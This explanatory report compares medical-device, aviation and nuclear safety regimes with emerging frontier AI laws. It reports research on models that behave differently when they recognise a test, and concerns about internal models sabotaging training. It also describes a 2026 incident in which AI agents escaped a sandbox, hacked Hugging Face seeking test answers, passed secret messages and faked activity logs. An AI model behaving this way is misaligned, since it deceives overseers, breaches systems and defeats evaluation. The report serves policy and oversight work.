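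If a maker compared each version only with the last, a margin like this could let small losses add up. Five updates, each 10 points worse than the one before, could turn a program that detects 90% of cases into one that detects 40%. The FDA's monitor example avoids this by comparing every update with the original. The law similarly requires a competitor that uses an updated device as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, unless the FDA has since cleared the updated one.

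Most makers don't yet use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in only 28 of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in May that most makers were still not using them. One reason may be that a company has to know years ahead how it will want to change its product. The EU's AI Act, which also covers general-purpose models, already requires no new assessment for changes planned in advance. A proposed reform would add such plans to EU device law, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate the changes they will need.

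### What is known about AI devices already on sale?

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three-quarters are for radiology. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 devices that had come through 510(k) among the 1,247 then on the list, or 96%. None of the devices on the list uses generative AI. In a 2026 discussion paper on devices that do, the FDA asks how to evaluate an AI system whose job is to supervise another one, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026).

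Evidence that these devices help patients is scarce. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for half of the devices it examined, and only 2% of those studies were randomised trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to a registered trial. Most of those trials measured accuracy, and only three measured results such as deaths or serious illness. The search relied on links in FDA documents, so it may have missed some trials. Accuracy may be enough for a program that only measures the size of an organ on a scan, but it is weaker evidence for one that influences treatment, because finding more disease doesn't always make people healthier.

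It is less clear that devices without clinical studies are more likely to go wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, some more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the usual rate for 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

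*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices, allowing for how long each had been on sale. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but adjusting for other differences removed much of this gap. For a typical device, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. The difference between device types was much larger. Products that combined software with hardware had more than four times the recall rate of software alone, so some of these recalls probably had nothing to do with AI.

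### Finding problems after sale

When devices reach the market with little clinical evidence, the FDA relies heavily on post-market surveillance to find the harmful ones. Since 1984, FDA rules have required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Congress extended part of the duty to hospitals in 1990. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

Many device problems are never reported to the FDA. In 1986 congressional auditors estimated that the agency learned of less than 1% of those that occurred in hospitals. A nurse may not realise that a device contributed to a patient's death, and a busy hospital gains little by filing a report. Manufacturers know more but have a reason to interpret their reporting duty narrowly. Philips recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them could break down and enter patients' airways.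 ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* later found that the company had withheld from the FDA most of the more than 3,700 complaints it had received over 11 years.

For about 20 years, the FDA let some manufacturers report well-known problems in summaries that did not appear in MAUDE, its public database. It ended the programme in 2019 and released more than five million of the reports. Even a complete set would not show how risky a device is, because MAUDE doesn't record how many people use the device without trouble. Doctors can calculate a failure rate from national registries that follow every patient with an artificial hip, which is how doctors in Australia and Britain discovered the problem with the ASR.

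The database seems to work especially badly for AI. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices published in 18 European countries for reports about the 43 recalled devices in their study. They found none for 22 of the devices, although their search may have missed reports filed under other names. A gradual loss of accuracy is even harder to detect because, as *AEGIS* points out, it does not count as a reportable event. If a hospital buys new scanners and its software then misses a few more cancers each month, each missed cancer looks like an ordinary mistake. To notice the change, someone has to compare the software's results with what doctors later learn about the patients, and American law does not generally require hospitals to do that.

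## Which parts of these regimes carry over to AI development, and which do not?

People disagree about whether older industries are a good guide to regulating general-purpose AI models, partly because these models have no single job. When a hospital's diagnostic software starts to miss cancers, by contrast, doctors know what it was meant to find.

Supporters of applying these regimes to AI see a pattern that has worked repeatedly. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compares nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals and finds much the same arrangement in each. The government decides how much risk is acceptable, the company shows that its product stays within the limit, and inspectors check. AI companies have mostly set their own limits and judged their own compliance. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) also calls for outside oversight of AI, and says that aviation does not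 rely on manufacturers' own assurances that their aircraft are safe. This overstates the independence of aviation's checks, since Boeing's employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX, but the FAA still had the power to refuse certification.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and collects the objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. AI also changes quickly, private companies build most of it, outsiders have trouble detecting it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Critics mostly aim these objections at proposals for international control. They apply less to domestic safety rules, because an inspector with a legal right to enter a company's offices doesn't have to detect a secret programme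 from abroad. Hatz adds that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it is worth knowing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Both camps can be partly right. Each feature of the older regimes depends on particular conditions, and AI meets some of them.

### Intended use, known hazards and failure data

The FDA judges a medical device for a stated use. If a program looks for one lung disease, reviewers know which patients to test it on and what counts as a mistake. A general-purpose model has no single use, since it might help with a school essay, a bank's software or a chemistry problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) points out that many AI risks depend on where someone uses a system rather than on what the underlying model can do. Existing regulators can deal with many of those risks by approving particular applications, such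 as a diagnostic product built on a general model.

The remaining dangers come with the model itself. For these, a regulator could list outcomes to prevent, such as the model giving serious help to someone making a pathogen, instead of asking whether the model is safe for its intended use. This is workable, but it protects people only from the dangers on the list.

Engineers in older industries can also say how their products fail. Carmakers rate a fault by how much harm it could do, how likely it is to cause an accident, and how easily the driver could avoid one. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, argues that nobody can do this properly for a language model. Nobody knows everything the model can do, so the worst outcome is unclear, and engineers can't trace a failure to a separate part as they could with a car's brakes. Researchers understand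 models better now, but they still can't divide one into components with known failure rates. They can list plausible disasters and put safeguards against each, but analysts may leave out or dismiss the hazard that matters most, as happened with the flood at Fukushima.

AI developers have plenty of data on ordinary mistakes. They can measure how often a model invents a fact or obeys a request it should refuse, using far more examples than nuclear analysts have for pumps. They have no record of catastrophes, and the nuclear industry has had very few, but its analysts can combine the failure rates of many parts into an estimate for the whole plant. AI developers have no equivalent method, so data on near misses is especially useful to them. They could collect it through a shared system for reporting cases in which a model got round its safeguards, modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots, which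 would not require anyone to calculate a probability.

### Could a developer prove safety by testing?

The lack of past data would matter less if a developer could simply test a model for long enough. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. If failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of managing it:

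e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ, or about 3 ÷ λ

If λ is one in a billion, T is about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years for one machine. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same rule of thumb, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence.

Testing of this kind used to be impractical. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight computers that fail about once in 10 billion hours, a tenth as often as aviation's limit allows. They calculated that 10,000 of these computers would typically need more than a century to show one failure, and thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten computers. With enough chips, a developer can run many more copies of an AI model. A million copies would complete three billion hours of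 testing in about four months.

But a million copies would also have more opportunities to fail. The world's airliners fly very roughly 100 million hours a year, so a fault that causes a crash once in a billion hours would do so about once a decade. A million AI copies working around the clock would run for nearly nine billion hours a year, so the same failure rate would cause about nine disasters a year.

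To limit a million continuously running copies to one disaster a decade, the developer would need a rate of about one disaster per 90 billion hours of operation. Proving that rate by testing a million copies would take 30 years. If the test fleet is as large as the real one, the test has to last about three times as long as the interval the developer wants between disasters, however many copies there are.

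### What the test hours would leave out

The calculation also assumes that each test hour provides new evidence. A tester who asks a thousand copies of a model the same question learns little more than they would from asking one. Copies also share their faults, so a prompt that makes one copy ignore its safeguards will probably work on the rest, whereas a worn valve usually fails on one aircraft at a time.

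Ladkin warns that the rule holds only if the system receives the same mix of inputs in use as it did in testing. He gives the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. A customer whose equipment happened to produce that combination would see repeated failures in a program that had never failed before. People constantly find new uses for AI models, so the mix of inputs keeps changing. Criminals also search for inputs that cause failures, and can then use them repeatedly, even if ordinary users would rarely come across them.

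The tester must also notice every failure. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a developer may never learn that an answer about chemistry helped a poisoner. The chance of failure must also not depend on what the system did earlier, and that assumption is doubtful for an AI agent that works on one task for weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, anticipated the general problem. They wrote that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests possible, but that the doubt then shifts to the test set-up and the method of telling right answers from wrong ones.

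Outside testers can remove some of that doubt. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model might learn to behave better when tested without anyone intending it.

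*SayDo* (2026) examined how models handle dangerous tasks, both when they reply once to a request and when they control a simulated robot step by step. Among the runs with visible reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of the single replies and 6% of the robot runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of runs when it was suspicious and 39% when it was not. The other two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also acted unsafely less often when they were suspicious. This does not prove that suspicion made the models safer, because a blatantly dangerous request could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one run, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it poured the liquid anyway.

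Experiments that change a model's reasoning give better evidence about cause and effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which removing a model's thoughts about being tested increased covert misbehaviour and adding them reduced it. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

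The effect of recognising a test on a model's behaviour seems to vary a good deal between models. It is still a serious problem for any rule that relies on a pass mark, because a model may recognise a test even when its written reasoning doesn't show it. If models do behave better when tested, more hours of testing will only give a more precise estimate of how they behave in tests.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

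If testing can't prove that a model is safe enough, a regulator could ask for a safety case, the structured argument that British nuclear operators have to write. Researchers have been adapting the method to frontier AI since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute made it a research priority, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks. Some safety cases argue that a model lacks the skill to cause a particular disaster, usually because it did badly on tests of that skill, but this argument stops working as models improve. Others argue that the developer's safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause the disaster.

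Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin to design a system and update it until they scrap the system. AI researchers concentrate on the decision to deploy, and argue that a model is safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Airlines trust an engine because its makers were careful throughout its development, and tests such as those for bird strikes are only part of the evidence. By that standard, an AI safety case would cover what went into the training data, whether the training rewarded deception, how managers dealt with warnings, and how the company will monitor the model after release.

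Feakins and colleagues also find more technical faults. One template on cyberattacks backs a claim with test results but leaves out the reasoning that should connect them. Another proposal would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although people use safety cases because fixed standards do not suit every system. The same proposal counts only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask when the well-known AI problem of a badly specified goal would become serious enough to qualify.

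Other critics doubt that safety cases are worth saving. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that they have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. They think Greenblatt is objecting to "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. Their reply is fair in principle, but following tradition does not prevent paper safety. The contractors who wrote the useless safety case for the Nimrod worked in an industry with long experience of the method.

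The critique is most persuasive about track record. Supporters recommend safety cases for AI because other industries have used them successfully. AI companies can't rely on that record if they leave out the practices behind it, and adopting those practices would not by itself give them the same record. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how well recommended practices work even for conventional software, and much of the confidence in aircraft software comes from decades of safe flying. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, attribute the safety of today's reactors partly to decades of trial and error. They expect it will be hard to reach the certainty needed for AI in nuclear plants with traditional safety cases.

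The British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable also gives strange results when the worst outcome is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the duty can help a developer decide when to stop adding precautions. But a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At £2 million for each death prevented, close to the value British officials use, removing that risk would be worth £16 billion. The law would require the developer to spend even more, unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Nobody can tell a one in a million risk from a one in a billion risk, so the test would give the developer little guidance on when to stop.

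A safety case is useful because it makes a company write down its reasoning, so that outsiders can challenge it. But an accepted case does not prove that the system is safe.

### Why approval at release comes too late

Aircraft change slowly enough for regulators to keep up. Boeing was still amending the 737's 1967 type certificate half a century later, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model several times a year. A four-month test of one model could end after its successor had gone on sale. Approving planned changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, would help with routine updates, but frontier developers often can't say what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it.

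Approval before release also assumes that the danger starts with release. An airliner carries no passengers until it has its certificates, but an AI company can use a model for months without offering it to anyone else. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies sometimes use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a public chatbot can't do. If an internal model sabotaged the training of its successor or helped a dishonest employee, the harm would happen before the company had to seek approval. Thieves could also steal the model's weights before then.

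Internal deployment may not have a clear starting date. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and connect it to more tools throughout February. By March it could be a much more capable system, although no single change seemed important enough to report. Regular reports to a regulator would help, but Kwon and Casper note that officials who receive only summaries have to take the company's word for what it is running. They contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing a drug on people.

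### Precedents for regulating use before sale

American law already regulates many dangerous things before anyone sells them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects examples that a lawmaker could adapt.

The strictest rules concern possession. A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it can hold the Ebola virus for any purpose. It needs plans for security, biological safety and emergencies, and the Attorney General must carry out a security check. This approach fits frontier AI in one important respect, since a thief could do great harm with either a virus or model weights. But officials already know that Ebola is dangerous and can put it on a list. For a new AI model, they would need another trigger for registration, such as the computing power used in training or the results of early tests.

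A permit for internal AI could limit its use much as the FAA limits the use of experimental aircraft. A company that wants to test a new design in flight must tell the FAA the purpose, the area and the estimated number of flights or hours. The aircraft may not fly outside that area or over a densely populated one. An AI permit could list the tasks a model may do and the systems it may reach. Containing the model would be harder, because software with an internet connection is not confined to one area. Stix and colleagues put aircraft and test reactors in an appendix partly because accidents with them tend to be more local.

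Test reactors go through largely the same licensing process as commercial ones, including a safety analysis and a security plan, even though they are mainly used for research. A company therefore can't avoid scrutiny by saying it has nothing to sell yet.

The rules for new chemicals are lighter and depend on scale. A company making small quantities for research must consider the known health risks and warn the people who may be exposed. To test-market the chemical, it must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and say how much it will make and how many people may receive it. A company developing a new pesticide needs a permit before field tests and must submit its earlier toxicity findings.

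A similar scale for AI would spare small experiments from the full process, which matters because researchers constantly train and discard models. The hard part would be deciding when an experiment had become large enough to need the full process. Stix and colleagues propose that developers start by regulating themselves, with one team to test each model before internal use and a separate board to decide who may use it and for what. This would be quicker to set up than a licence, but a developer could abandon it under pressure from competitors.

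### Models that nobody can recall

Regulators and manufacturers in older industries can correct some approval mistakes after a product is in use. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX, and DePuy recalled its hip implant, though many patients then needed surgery. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers is better placed, because it can correct or withdraw the model for every customer within hours.

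A developer loses this power if it publishes the weights. Anyone can then keep a copy and retrain it to remove the safeguards, often at low cost. The developer can't see how people use the model, so post-market surveillance loses its best source of information. Hatz notes that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Someone who steals the design of a bomb still has to find uranium, but someone with the weights needs only computer chips, which have many legitimate uses. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would create much the same problem.

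Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, and it should include tests with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release as one option. A developer could offer a model through its own service for several months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming emerged.

Releasing model weights openly also has safety benefits. *SayDo* bases its comparison of suspicious and unsuspecting runs on open-weight models, while OpenAI's models revealed their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions. Controlling all weights as strictly as Ebola samples would hinder such research, and would be excessive for a model that adds little to what people can already download.

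### Few firms, shared reputations and foreign approvals

Only a handful of companies compete at the leading edge of AI, as the Ada Lovelace Institute observed in 2023. A regulator could therefore afford to supervise them closely by placing staff inside each frontier developer, as the NRC does at each nuclear plant. Those staff would not supervise the many more companies that build products on the frontier developers' models or run open-weight ones. More developers will also be able to build dangerous models if the cost of training them falls.

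The small number of firms would help less with peer inspection like INPO's at nuclear plants. When American utilities founded INPO, most served separate areas, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets.

AI companies also have less reason than nuclear utilities to care about one another's failures. Verma and Williams quote a saying in the nuclear industry that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere", and describe how investment dried up after each major accident. If a chatbot embarrasses the company that made it, rivals may even benefit, because customers can switch to their products. A catastrophe would probably damage the whole industry, but fear of one may not be enough to make companies police one another beforehand. It was not enough for American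 utilities before Three Mile Island, and even afterwards their efforts to police one another needed the backing of the NRC's power.

Aviation regulators save a great deal of work by accepting one another's approvals. The FAA and its European counterpart have an agreement to do this, based on similar rules and long experience of each other's work. European officials still carried out their own review of the 737 MAX before letting it fly again. AI regulators have few approvals to recognise and no agreed tests. They could begin by accepting audits of how a company manages risk, much as medical device makers can use one quality standard in several countries.

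Cooperation between rival powers would be harder to carry over. Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, as described by Hatz, found that sharing complex safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Details of how an AI model fails could also be sensitive, because they could help someone attack it.

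### What a lawmaker could borrow

| Feature | What it depends on | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Company must make the case for safety | A regulator that can refuse permission | Transfers |
| Reporting of accidents and near misses | People who recognise failures and can report them safely | Transfers |
| Inspectors on site | A small number of firms | Transfers for frontier developers |
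| Permits before sale | A known hazard in a known place | Transfers with changes: needs a trigger, such as computing power, and limits on what the model can reach |
| Approval for an intended use | One stated purpose | Transfers with changes: approve applications separately, and test models for listed dangers |
| Hazard analysis | Known ways of failing | Transfers with changes: can guide safeguards but not give reliable probabilities |
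| Safety cases | Good design records, accepted standards and operating experience | Transfers with changes: must cover development and internal use |
| Approval of changes in advance | Changes the maker can predict | Transfers with changes: suits routine updates but not new models |
| Inspection by other companies | Shared reputation and little rivalry | Transfers with changes: needs compulsion and protection for trade secrets |
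| Recognition of foreign approvals | Similar rules and trust between regulators | Transfers with changes: could start with audits of companies |
| Grounding or recall | Control over the product after sale | Transfers for models on the developer's own computers, but not for published weights |
| One-in-a-billion failure limit | Independent parts with known failure rates | Does not transfer |
| Single approval at release | No serious danger before release and little change afterwards | Does not transfer |

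## What safety rules do AI developers already face?

By December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force on the safety of the most capable AI models, and New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government had obtained promises from the leading developers, but no statute backed them. Several governments had also announced plans for stricter rules. Like older safety regimes, the four laws require developers to write a plan for managing risk and to report accidents. They do not require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, the requirement that gives the FAA and the NRC most of their power.

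### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for how people use them. The strictest duties on models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

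The European Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). These measures can include withdrawing a model from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

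Most leading developers have chosen to meet these duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework covering at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also sends the AI Office a report on each new model. A company has two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, and five days to report the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has come to harm.

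Martino Lena complains that the code tells companies where to disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model are one example. When a model refuses a dangerous request in a test, the tester can't tell whether it could have complied. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's abilities. It disclosed this cautious choice, but another company could make the opposite one, and regulators would struggle to compare the two sets of results.

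The rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, work more like European device law, in that companies that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply. The committee writing those standards missed its April 2025 deadline. Without them, each company must work out for itself what the Act's broad requirements mean. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models do not depend on these standards.

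### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the bill's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

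A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects listed in the law, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

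Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. They also may not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

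The law also adds whistleblower protections, but only for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Older state law offers some protection to other staff.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's SB 53 word for word but gives officials more power. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write detailed rules, and the attorney general can sue companies for penalties. The office must agree to a large developer's schedule for reporting on internal use, whereas California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule. New York gives developers 72 hours to report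 an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement only has to list names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so a company could file one however bad its safety record.

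Illinois adopted its version, SB 315, in July 2026. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026). The whistleblower rules and disclosures to the state begin in January 2027, and large developers have until January 2028 to comply with the rules on safety frameworks and outside audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only Illinois requires such audits. The firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers are unlikely to build separate models for each state.

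| Law | Main companies covered | Start date | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
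| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027, frameworks and audits January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalties differ much more than the duties do. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year could face an EU fine of $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In the worked example based on Shavell's model, the firm saved roughly $205 million by neglecting safety, so California would have to prove more than 200 violations to make that choice unprofitable. Bad publicity and lawsuits might still deter a real company.

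### Rules that companies write for themselves

All four laws are mostly management-based. SB 53, for instance, requires a developer to have thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not specify what they should be. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) observes that no rule in California sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The state laws nevertheless make voluntary promises binding. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment, but now California can sue it.

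Defenders of this approach usually argue that regulators don't yet know enough to write better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies choose how to manage the risks and disclose what they have done. The government is then meant to check their claims, but California gave its officials few means of doing so.

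Under SB 53, a company can also change its framework without anyone's consent, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers have already made such changes. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if a model came close to certain danger levels.

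Under SB 53, AI developers are the first to interpret the safety rules they write for themselves. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, which OpenAI did not appear to have in place. OpenAI disputed this, saying that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A court would have to settle the dispute by interpreting a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

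### What the first year of SB 53 showed

The most serious test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

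Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why a company might not have to report such an attack. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer has to report it only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The fourth kind involves a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Writing in July, Arnold and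 Llerena thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but would have most trouble with the catastrophic risk condition, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The New York and Illinois laws define incidents in the same way.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That claim seems too strong, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke the models into deceiving it. Evidence of deception also grew after Arnold and Llerena wrote. In late August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an investigation of the attack. Mission Local reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The case for a mandatory report therefore looks stronger than it did in July, and depends mainly on whether the attack showed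 a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Officials would need the details of an incident to judge that, but SB 53 requires the company to make the judgement before officials receive those details.

Officials would not have learned much from a report anyway. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what else officials would need to know, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether earlier warning signs had appeared. METR and Redwood could answer some questions only because OpenAI gave them access, on terms that an airline could not set for the NTSB after a crash. They studied 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

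An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so, especially as he was running for Congress at the time. Nobody can know whether audits would have caught the weakness in OpenAI's sandbox.

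Hugging Face was one of several victims. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

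There is some evidence that frameworks affect what companies do. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted outside experts who thought that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack had reached "critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. The following month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, after finding that it reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The pause was to last until stronger security controls were in place. OpenAI had a framework before SB 53 existed, so it might have paused the work without the law. But since January 2026 it could have faced a penalty for ignoring that framework.

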